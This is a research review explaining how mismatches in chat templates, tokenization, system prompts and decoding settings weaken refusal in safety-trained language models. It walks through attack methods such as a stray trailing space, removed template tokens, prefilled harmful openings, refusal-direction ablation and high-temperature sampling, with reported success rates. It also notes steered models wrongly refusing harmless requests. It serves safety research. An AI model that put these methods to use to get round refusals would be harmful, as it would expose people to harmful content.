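# Chat template and decoding mismatches between safety training and deployment

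## How a chat message becomes tokens and a reply

A chat model is a large language model trained to answer messages and to refuse requests for harmful help. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation and a few reserved symbols, each with its own number) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Other software converts the conversation into this sequence, then uses these probabilities to pick the reply one token at a time. The developer trains the model on sequences in one exact format, and tests of its refusals use a particular method of picking tokens. People who later deploy the model can change both the format and the method, and may do so without noticing.

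A configuration mismatch is a difference between a model's setup in safety training or testing and its setup in deployment. The difference can be in the template that formats the conversation, the instructions that precede it, the way text is split into tokens, or the settings that control how each next token is chosen. Researchers disagree about how much such mismatches weaken refusal, and about whether to fix them in the model or in the software around it. Much of the disagreement depends on mechanical details, which are easiest to follow with a harmless question, "What is the capital of France?"

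### From a list of messages to one text

Applications store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and text. The "user" role marks what the person typed, and the "assistant" role marks the model's replies. The "system" role marks the system prompt, the instructions that the developer or deployer places before the conversation. A safety prompt is a system prompt with instructions to be safe or to refuse harmful requests.

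The chat template turns this list into a single text. It is usually a small program written in the templating language Jinja and distributed with the model. Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template*, part of the manual for the Transformers library, which many people use to run open models, describes a typical template. The program loops over the messages and, for each one, prints a marker with the role, then the text, then an end marker. If the caller asks for it, the program finishes by printing the opening of a new assistant message.

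The markers are mostly control tokens: reserved tokens that signal structure and that ordinary writing does not produce. The sequence that results is the rendered prompt. Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the format page for a family of open models from 2024, has the question about France fully rendered. In order, the pieces are:

1. A beginning-of-text token.
2. A header for the system prompt: a token that opens the header, the plain word "system", a token that closes the header, and two newlines.
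3. The system prompt itself. It has one line with the date at which the model's training knowledge stops (December 2023), one line with the current date (23 July 2024), and the sentence "You are a helpful assistant".
4. An end-of-turn token.
5. A header of the same build with the word "user", two newlines, and the question.
6. Another end-of-turn token.
7. A header with the word "assistant", with no message after it.

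Nine of these tokens are control tokens. The person who asked about France did not type them or the two dates.

A chat model continues whatever sequence it receives, and an open assistant header at the end of the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that without this header, the model may go on writing the user's message instead of replying to it. The same guide says Llama models don't need the header. That was true of Llama 2, where the reply directly follows a marker that closes the user's message, but from Llama 3 onwards every prompt must end with an assistant header, according to Meta's *Llama 3*. After its answer, the model generates an end-of-turn token and the server stops generation. A caller can also write the first words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there, which is called prefilling. Transformers supports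 this by leaving off the token that would have closed the message.

A base model, meaning a model before its developer trains it for chat, doesn't need this formatting. Meta's format for the base version of Llama 3.1 is the beginning-of-text token followed by raw text. A base model given the question about France in that form might answer it or continue with a list of more quiz questions.

There is no common standard for the markers. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that different teams made from the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct encloses the user's message between an opening and a closing instruction marker, while Zephyr-7B puts a role marker before each message. Hugging Face warns that such models would have "drastically worse performance" with the wrong control tokens. Formats also change within a model family. Meta used instruction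 markers and a separate pair of system markers for Llama 2, then switched to role headers for Llama 3. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows that the header and end-of-turn tokens were renamed for Llama 4. A prompt that is correct for one generation therefore contains strings that have no reserved meaning in the next.

Templates do more than format messages. Many insert today's date into the system prompt, so the same conversation renders differently on different days. Some also have settings that the caller can change. For example, Qwen-3 models can write out reasoning before they answer, and if the caller turns this off, the template puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the reply, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains. The template for QwQ, a related model, always opens a reasoning block. Jinja also prints stray spaces and line breaks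 from the template's source unless the template's writer suppresses them, and Hugging Face notes that whitespace absent from training can harm performance.

### Why the same text can give different tokens

After rendering, the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Nearly all current models use subword tokenization. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large text sample until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

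Because spaces are so common, tokenizers almost always merge them into the word that follows. "Paris" at the start of a line and "Paris" after a space are therefore two different tokens with unrelated numbers, though a reader sees the same word. A space with no word after it becomes a token of its own. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, show this with the tokenizer of Falcon, an open model. One of their prompts takes up 19 tokens. Adding a single space after the assistant marker at the end makes it 20, and the last token is one that was rare in the model's training data. They also ran the tokenizers of their test models over 10,000 samples of web text and found that a lone space was most often followed by a number. The added space, invisible on screen, therefore puts the model in a context typical of numbered lists just as the reply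 begins.

Newlines behave similarly. The Llama 3 vocabulary has one token for a single newline and a different one for two in a row, so dropping one of the two newlines after a header replaces a token rather than deleting it. This is presumably why Meta's *Llama Models* tells developers to follow the formats closely and keep every newline they specify.

Most control tokens have a visible spelling, which a tokenizer can convert into either the reserved token or several ordinary tokens, depending on its settings. The two results look identical in a log, but only the reserved token marked structure in training. The beginning-of-text token often causes trouble because the template normally prints it and some tokenizers also add it automatically. Software that renders the template and tokenizes the result in separate steps can therefore produce it twice, so Hugging Face recommends doing both in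 a single call.

### How refusal gets attached to the format

Training starts with a huge body of general text, which yields the base model. Safety training comes afterwards, usually in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's side. Write x for the rendered prompt and y_1, …, y_n for the tokens of the desired reply. Training then lowers the quantity

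L = − Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

which amounts to raising the probability of the refusal, token by token, given that particular x.

The next stage trains on comparisons or scores instead of fixed answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates replies to x, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference methods skip the scoring model and raise the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected reply to the same x. When the request is harmful, the preferred or higher-scoring reply is a refusal.

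In both stages, x has normally been through the chat template. Hugging Face advises developers to apply the template to the whole dataset before training starts, so that the training tokens match those in later use, and Lin and colleagues describe model-specific templates as the normal practice in fine-tuning for safety. If every example of a refusal sits between the same markers, the data fit the rules "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests that arrive between these markers" equally well, and nothing in the loss favours the broader rule. A model may still learn the broader rule, because the request is much more informative about the right reply than markers that never vary. How far any given model has done so has to be tested.

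There is good evidence that refusal can also depend on another surface feature, the grammatical form of the request. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rephrased 100 harmful commands ("Write a…") in seven other forms, such as questions and conditionals, without changing the meaning. In all 16 models they tested, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer at least once in ten tries rose by 15 to 71 percentage points under the worst form. To look for the cause, they examined three open datasets for this later phase of training and found that most requests in them were commands. Using more varied sentence forms in the training data cut the worst-case share from 85% to 8%. The study used the correct template throughout, so it didn't directly test template changes, but its results make it harder to assume that a model trained to refuse requests in one form will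 refuse them in every other.

### From probabilities to a reply

For each position the model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. Decoding settings determine how software gets from these scores to an actual token. The main one is temperature, T, which enters the formula that converts scores to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the leading token, and a higher one spreads it out. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j) / T), so doubling the temperature takes the square root of that ratio, turning odds of 100 to 1 into 10 to 1. As T approaches zero, all the probability goes to the token with the highest score. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting, which means it always picks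 the most probable token.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reply about France could start with only three tokens, and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Setting | "The" (score 2) | "Paris" (score 1) | "It" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| T = 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| T = 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |

Two further settings cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable and discards the rest. Top-p keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In either case the software rescales what remains so that it sums to one, and draws from it. With k = 2 and T = 1, "It" drops out, and the other two have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. Top-p of 0.9 has the same result at T = 1, because the two leading tokens add up to 0.910. At T = 2 they add up to only about 0.81, so all three survive. The settings interact,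 in other words, and a temperature on its own does not fix how much of the tail a deployment samples from. (This assumes that the software applies temperature before the cut. If the cut comes first, the same two tokens survive at any temperature.)

The choice of opening hardly matters for the question about the capital of France, since each of the three can lead to a correct answer, but it can matter a great deal for a harmful request. The model conditions every later token on the earlier ones, and Lin and colleagues, following earlier work on jailbreaks, note that changing the first token is often enough to switch the whole reply between refusal and compliance. A sampled reply can therefore comply where the greedy one refuses.

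### Where the settings live and which one wins

The template and the recommended decoding settings usually come with the model, in different files. Transformers saves the template in its own file in the tokenizer's directory, but older models often have it in the general tokenizer configuration. AWS's *Handling Custom Chat Templates and Tokenizers* lists both locations, and a separate JSON file, as options for customers importing a model into Amazon's hosting service. The decoding settings are in `generation_config.json`. In Transformers, values that a programmer passes in the call that generates text override these settings.

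vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving models to many users at once. It takes the template from the tokenizer configuration, and vLLM's *Online Serving* makes a template there a requirement for chat. The operator can supply another when starting the server. A single request may also carry a template, but vLLM has an option for trusting such templates, and it is off by default.

vLLM uses the decoding settings in the request first, fills any gaps from the model's `generation_config.json`, and then falls back on its own defaults. The server loads the file automatically, and vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* notes that the model creator's values can therefore replace vLLM's defaults. An operator can make the server ignore the file, or can override individual entries, which vLLM then merges with the rest of the file. Modular, which makes a competing server, explicitly documents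 the same order of precedence. Two people who both "use the default settings" of one model can therefore be sampling at different temperatures, because one server read the file and the other did not.

llama.cpp, a program popular for running models on personal computers, uses a format called GGUF that packs everything into one file. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe how the template sits there as metadata next to the weights and the tokenizer configuration. The server's manual, which Debian distributes, lists an option that overrides metadata entries by name at start-up. The manual's own example, in the edition of December 2025 from Debian, turns off the automatic beginning-of-text token.

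Developers tend to release full-precision weights, and volunteers usually convert them into the smaller GGUF files that users run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them. Many of those templates should differ because they belong to different models, but nothing in the format guarantees that a file's template is the one used in training. In some cases, nobody outside the developer could check. Of the eight open model families that Lin and colleagues examined in 2024, only four had a published description of the template used in fine-tuning, and only five had a template configuration on Hugging Face.

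### Where deployment can depart from training

Taken in the order in which a request meets them, these are the places where a mismatch can enter:

- **The template as a whole.** A deployer may send raw text without a template, or use one from another model. Fine-tuning can also replace it: Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* include a function that copies a template from one model to another and adds the new control tokens to the vocabulary.
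- **Details of the rendering.** The beginning-of-text token may be missing or doubled, a newline may be lost, or the assistant header may be absent. In nm-vllm's *OpenAI Compatible Server*, an offshoot of vLLM, a single field in the request controls that header. Released models and servers have had faults of this sort.
- **The system prompt.** A deployer may drop the one that was present in training or testing, or write a new one. The template may also add text that the deployer never sees.
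- **The opening of the reply.** A reasoning switch or a prefill puts tokens after the assistant header that were not there in training.
- **The tokenizer.** vLLM lets an operator load the tokenizer from a different source, or a different version, than the weights.
- **Decoding.** Temperature, top-p and top-k may come from the request, the operator, the model's file or the server.

Tests can introduce the same differences. The lm-evaluation-harness guide *chat templates* shows that this common benchmarking tool sets both the chat template and the system prompt through command-line options. A published refusal score may therefore come from a configuration that matches neither training nor anyone's deployment.

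### How researchers measure refusal

To see what a mismatch does, researchers send a model the same set of harmful requests under two configurations and compare the replies. A judge, which may be a person, another model, or a simple rule, labels each reply as a refusal or as compliance. The compliance rate is the share of replies to harmful requests that do what the request asks. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that count as answered harmfully under a study's own rule. The term ASR is standard even when there is no attacker and the only change is a stray space.

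The rules for counting a reply as harmful differ a good deal. Lin and colleagues counted any reply that contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The rule was right for 74 of the 80 replies they read by hand. Such a rule counts gibberish as harmful, which matters particularly in template experiments because a badly broken prompt often produces gibberish. Klerings and colleagues counted a reply only if WildGuard, a model built to classify such exchanges, classified it as both compliant and harmful. WildGuard agreed with human labels on 91.7% of 120 replies. In nine of the ten disagreements, it classified a reply as a refusal when the human had labelled it compliant, so on this evidence their figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

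The number of tries per request matters at least as much as the judge. Klerings and colleagues report ASR@10, which counts a request as a success if any of ten sampled replies is harmful. If each reply to a request has an independent probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in ten is 1 − (1 − q)^10, which is about 40% for q = 0.05. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, so repeated tries add nothing. In their results for Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google, switching from commands to the worst grammatical form raised ASR@10 by 60 percentage points and ASR under greedy decoding by 24.

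## The case that refusal is tied to the training format

Safety training presents refusals in one format, and on one view, much of what a model learns there stays tied to that format. Some of the evidence comes from research on how models refuse, which suggests that a chat model largely decides whether to refuse in the first few tokens of its reply, using information gathered at the template tokens just before them. If so, changing the template would disrupt that decision even if the request stayed the same. The other evidence comes from experiments that changed the template and counted refusals.

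### The first tokens of the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. They compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, and used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply was harmful.

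The chat models' refusals usually began the same way. Llama-2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues then prefilled similar openings in the base models, which have had no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its measured effect just by making a few opening words more likely.

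To find out whether it does work this way, they took harmful answers to the same requests, written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and ran them through the base and chat versions of each model. At each position k in the answer, they compared the two sets of next-token probabilities using the KL divergence:

D_k = Σ_v p_chat(v | x, y_<k) · log [ p_chat(v | x, y_<k) / p_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

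Here x is the prompt, y_<k is the harmful answer up to position k, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero where the two models agree, and it grows as the chat model moves probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. It was far higher at the first few positions than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. Consistent with this, prefilling more harmful tokens at the start of the reply raised the chat models' rate of harmful replies from near zero to over 50%.

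Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start to help and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. The depth of the effect depends on the training method, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as a standard preference method did.

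These experiments don't involve the template, but they are relevant to it because the first token of the reply directly follows the template's last token. Any change to the end of the template therefore acts on the prediction of that first token, which tends to determine the rest of the reply.

### A single direction inside the model

A model holds a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token in a prompt and updates that list layer by layer. Researchers can treat an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and ask whether some direction in that space corresponds to a behaviour.

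Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in all 13 open chat models they examined. The models came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The method is simple. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the request, and subtracted one average from the other:

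r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

This gives one candidate for each pair of layer and template token. They used a smaller validation set to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Two interventions then tested whether the model uses the direction. The first removed it by replacing each activation h with h − (r̂·h)r̂ at every layer and every token, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. The second added r to the activations at a single layer, which made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it couldn't provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

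If refusal depends this heavily on one quantity, disturbing that quantity alone could disrupt refusal. But Arditi and colleagues searched for the direction only at template tokens, so finding it there is not evidence that it is absent elsewhere. Later work has also looked in this region. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads the direction at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and at the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B, which in Meta's format is the end-of-turn token after the request.

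The idea of a single refusal direction also needs some qualification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ. Refusals based on safety or content policy resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of vague requests or of tasks beyond the model's ability. Adding any of these directions had a similar effect on behaviour, but removing them showed that refusal has several components.

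Arditi and colleagues also found that the system prompt can have a strong effect. They built the removal of the direction into the weights of several models and tested these on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, using its classifier to identify successful attacks. The altered Llama-2 7B had an ASR of 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, and 79.9% without it, so much of its refusal depended on text that any deployer can delete. Qwen 7B, which has a minimal system prompt, had an ASR of 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. A follow-up analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts alone doesn't explain the difference between the models, so the two families may respond to system prompts differently in general.

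### What the closing template tokens carry

Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, so the closing part of the template, between the request and the reply, can contain a great deal of information about the request, while the opening part contains none. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, call the closing part the template region. They argue that refusal decisions in safety-trained models depend too heavily on this region. They tested six models from the Gemma-2, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families.

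In their first experiment, Leong and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a token takes in information from earlier ones. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives a weight to every earlier token. The researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens. For each head, they added up the weight that the last prompt token gave to the request and, separately, to the template region, then compared these totals between harmful and harmless requests. Heads that changed strongly on harmful requests tended to shift attention from the request to the template region. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B-Instruct concentrated on the noun "tea" in a harmless request, but on the word "assistant" in the template when the request was harmful.

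Attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model's output depends on them, so the second experiment tested this by intervening. While the model processed a harmful request, the researchers replaced the information that heads read from either the template region or the request with information from a harmless request, leaving the other unchanged. They measured the effect with a linear probe, a simple classifier on the final activations that distinguished harmful from harmless inputs with 98.7% accuracy. Replacing the template region's information in a few important heads moved the probe's score far towards compliance, while replacing the request's information had little effect. In most models, the gap stayed large as the researchers included more heads.

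The same replacement also changed what the models wrote. Leong and colleagues applied it at the template tokens throughout each reply to a HarmBench request, leaving the harmful request intact, and used a classifier to judge whether the reply complied. The attack success rate matched or exceeded that of three purpose-built jailbreak methods. The difference was largest for the Llama-3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, which had resisted some of those jailbreaks fairly well.

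The template tokens come after the request, so it isn't surprising that they hold a summary of it, or that overwriting this summary with a harmless one leads the model to treat the request as harmless. The experiments are good evidence that the model relies more on the summary than on the request itself, but they don't show that the summary can form only at these particular tokens. If any tokens in the same place would work equally well, using a different template in deployment might do no harm.

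Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, deleted the closing template tokens altogether, so that the prompt ended with the request. On harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell in all three models they tested:

| Model | Refusals with closing template tokens | Refusals without them |
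|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

Most refusals remained. The increase in harmful output may also be smaller than it appears in the table, because a model can continue the user's message when the prompt has no assistant header, and that continuation would contain no refusal phrase.

Their work on the activations is perhaps more informative. They compared activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the template in cases where the model had made a mistake. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model went on to accept resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that the model accepts. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. These models seem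 to encode harmfulness by the end of the request and form the refusal afterwards, at the template tokens.

Zhao and colleagues backed this up with an intervention. They took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction made the models answer yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction still tended to produce "No". The models therefore represent harmfulness separately from refusal. On this account, a broken template interrupts the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, so a model may still recognise the harm when it fails to refuse.

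*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) comes closest to showing that the identity of the template tokens matters, as well as their position. The method inserts the assistant header into the middle of a reply. A linear classifier separated harmful replies from harmless ones much better using activations at the inserted header than using activations at the reply's own tokens. A single token from the header, even just the word "assistant", also worked far better than a generic token such as a newline. If the header tokens only gave the model a convenient place to summarize the reply so far, a newline should have worked about as well.

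A training experiment in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) shows that training can attach refusal to a fixed string that has nothing to do with safety. It fine-tuned models on safety examples in which the reply explains the problem with a request but doesn't explicitly refuse it. When every such reply began with "Thank you for asking!", the resulting models refused more harmless requests. The parallel with chat templates is loose, because a chat template also surrounds the harmless examples in training and so can't by itself distinguish them from the safety examples.

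### A stray space after the template

Lin and colleagues found the best-known behavioural evidence by accident, while running a different experiment with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. An error added an extra space to the end of the template, and the model answered harmful requests that it normally refused. They then tested eight model families on 100 requests from AdvBench, using each model's default template with and without the extra space. They present the result as a probe of robustness, not a practical attack, since only someone who controls the template can make the change.

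| Model | Harmful replies, default template | Harmful replies, one space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

A reply counted as "harmful" if it contained none of the phrases on the refusal list described earlier. This rule misclassifies some replies, but far too few to explain a rise from 3% to 100%. The smaller changes are less certain. With 100 requests, the six-point rise for MPT-7B could easily be chance, and Falcon-7B complied with most requests to begin with.

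With the default template, Vicuna-13B gave harmful replies to 1 of 100 requests and Llama-2-13B to none, so a safety test in the correct format could hardly have told them apart. When a space was added, Vicuna-13B gave harmful replies to 72 requests and Llama-2-13B still gave none. A low rate of harmful replies under test conditions is evidently a poor guide to how much a model's refusals depend on those conditions.

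Lin and colleagues base their explanation on tokenization. They found that a lone space in training text tends to precede a number, and proposed that the added space prompts the model to start a list, which overrides the tendency to refuse. The models' first tokens partly support this. No model began its reply with a number under the default template, but many affected models did when the space was added, although the pattern was weaker than in the training text. In Vicuna and MPT, which they report had some of the highest ASRs, the most likely first tokens before and after the change also overlapped very little.

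(MPT is an awkward example, as its first tokens changed a great deal while its rate of harmful replies barely moved. A disturbed opening doesn't always lead to compliance.)

Llama-2 resists the added space, probably because its reply format already begins with a space, so its training covered this position. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions, placing a space token before each example for only one copy. Adding a space then produced harmful replies to 23% of requests in the copy trained with the space token and 99% in the other. This is good causal evidence because the copies differed only in that token. However, the protection was narrow, as other punctuation marks still produced harmful replies from the retrained model.

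Other characters can have similar effects. Most of the punctuation marks tested made Falcon-7B comply almost every time, and a plus sign was effective against ChatGLM. But the outputs contained more gibberish with these characters than with the space, so part of the measured effect comes from the judge counting gibberish as compliance. An automated search of Vicuna's whole vocabulary found several single tokens that raised its compliance rate, to between 12% and 81%, but none matched the space. The space also reduced ability much less than it reduced refusal, and Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped only slightly. By the same reasoning, safety training might not cover a harmful request that is split into tokens in an unusual way, even if it is spelled normally.

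### Llama-2 with and without its chat tokens

Leaving out the chat tokens entirely is a more obvious error than a stray space. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on Llama-2-7b-chat. The paper mainly studies fine-tuned models, in which the choice of template mattered considerably more, but it also reports results for the original model in five formats. Some use Llama-2's instruction markers, while others give the request as plain text or in the layout of Alpaca, an older instruction dataset. The last adds the safety prompt that Meta recommended at the time.

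They used two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 requests) and their own DirectHarm4 (400). GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only replies rated 5 counted towards the ASR.

| Format | ASR, DirectHarm4 | ASR, AdvBench | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, no chat tokens | 11.75% | 0.19% | 15.31% |
| Alpaca layout, no chat tokens | 16.25% | 0.19% | 9.10% |
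| Chat tokens | 2.75% | 0.19% | 20.32% |
| Alpaca layout inside chat tokens | 4.75% | 0.00% | 20.62% |
| Chat tokens and safety prompt | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.52% |

On DirectHarm4, the chat tokens cut the number of harmful replies from 47 to 11, and the safety prompt removed the rest. So even a model unaffected by a stray space is less safe without its usual chat tokens. But when requests were sent as plain text, the model still avoided a fully harmful reply to nearly nine in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it refuses only inside the template. The strict scoring rule probably makes all these harmful-reply rates lower than matching against a list of refusal phrases would.

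The 0.19% on AdvBench is a single request, so testing the plain-text format on that benchmark alone would have suggested that the template made no difference. Lyu and colleagues built DirectHarm4 from four categories of request that had tended to get past their fine-tuned models, so it is more sensitive to a partial loss of refusal but less representative of harmful requests in general.

In the last column, adding the safety prompt reduced the share of mathematics problems solved from 20.32% to 6.52%, so the safest format was also the least capable at this task. On these numbers, a developer who dropped the safety prompt to get better answers would lose some protection.

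### Which models resist, and what is known of newer ones

A model's resistance to one change of format does not reliably predict its resistance to another. Llama-3-8B was almost unaffected by a trailing space, yet in the study by Zhao and colleagues it lost more refusals than either of the other models when the closing template tokens were missing. It also withstood ordinary jailbreaks better than interventions at the template region, which led Leong and colleagues to suggest that apparently strong safety training may partly reflect a stronger reliance on that region as a shortcut. Llama-2 performed best across these studies, but it too became less safe without its chat tokens or its system prompt.

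Nearly all of the controlled results above concern open models from 2023 and 2024, most with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Newer models have had more safety training, some of which may cover more formats, so the rates in the tables aren't reliable estimates for models released in 2025 or 2026. They also provide little evidence about closed models served through an API, where the provider normally applies the template and the customer can't alter it. Lin and colleagues could not test closed models for that reason.

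One informal, unreviewed test from January 2026 compared how small newer models responded to harmful requests with and without the template. Without it, refusals reportedly fell from 100% to 60% for Gemma-3-1b-it and from 80% to 40% for Qwen3-1.7B, and SmolLM2-1.7B refused nothing. The direction agrees with the earlier studies. The author's summary doesn't give the number of requests, which may have been very small, since every percentage is a multiple of 20. These are also among the smallest chat models available, so the result is at most a reason to run a proper test on larger ones.

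Such a test is hard to run cleanly. When Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, bypassed the template of Gemma 4 31B, three quarters of the replies collapsed into repetition, and the harm classifiers ended up scoring the repetition instead of any content. A cleaner approach is to remove the template but keep the roles clear by other means. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) does this by putting five fixed exchanges about neutral facts before the test request, with "User" and "Assistant" as plain labels. The model can then tell that it is supposed to reply, but seeing five questions answered could also encourage it to answer the sixth.

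### Models that reason before they answer

The argument about first tokens changes for the many recent models that write out a chain of reasoning before the reply. An ordinary chat model starts its reply with "I cannot" or "Sure" immediately after the template, whereas these models first generate reasoning, often hundreds of tokens long, which can turn toward refusal at any point.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) looked for that point in four open models. Two DeepSeek-R1 distillations and Qwen3-8B learned to reason by imitating a larger model's outputs. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned through reinforcement learning and was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

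For each of 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, the researchers generated five chains of reasoning and then five replies from each chain. An automatic evaluator, StrongREJECT, scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, scores varied much less among replies that shared a chain than among replies that shared only a prompt. The choice of chain would have made no difference if the prompt alone had determined whether a model refused. With GPT-OSS-20B, the chain almost completely determined the outcome, and the standard deviation among replies that shared a chain averaged 0.003.

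To find where in the chain the outcome was settled, they picked 32 prompts per model for which the chain clearly decided it. They cut each chain off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on, and had the model complete it ten times from each point. They show the results for two of the models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became more settled gradually over the whole chain, while in the DeepSeek distillation based on Llama-8B, it was often settled after a single sentence.

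Slight differences in that sentence could be enough to change whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, a chain that began with the model "trying to figure out how someone might" commit the crime led to an average compliance score of 0.98 over 15 replies, while one that began by noting that "someone is asking me how to" commit it scored 0.00. The same two openings had similar effects in the other DeepSeek distillation, with scores of 1.00 and 0.13. In these models, the dependence on the first few tokens has moved from the start of the reply to the start of the reasoning, which is now the text that directly follows the template.

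The refusal direction also survives, in a weaker form. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed it both from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and from the tokens of the reasoning. Removing it increased harmful compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in models without reasoning. It also typically lowered their scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models appears to be harder to separate from their other abilities.

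A model like GPT-OSS-20B could plausibly recover from a faulty template, because it has many chances to detect a harmful request after a bad start. This remains a prediction, since the study did not vary the template. The two models also differ in size as well as training, so the contrast between them could have more than one cause. Any such protection would also depend on the model reasoning before it replies. When a caller turns off Qwen3's reasoning, the reply starts immediately after the template tokens, as it does in the older models.

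## The case that decoding settings alone can undo refusal

If the first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses, the method of picking those tokens should matter too. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported this effect in 2023 in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. As later papers describe the result, changing the temperature, top-p or top-k was enough to make safety-trained open models of that time answer harmful requests they normally refused, without retraining the model or disguising the request.

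The finding is easy to explain with the decoding formulas. Later experiments show an effect in the same general direction, but its size varies widely between models, and some of the largest figures probably have causes other than decoding settings.

### How temperature changes the odds of a refusal

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request with only two tokens, one that always leads to refusal and one that always leads to compliance. At temperature 1, the refusing token has a probability of 0.98 and the complying token has a probability of 0.02, so the odds are 49 to 1 in favour of refusal.

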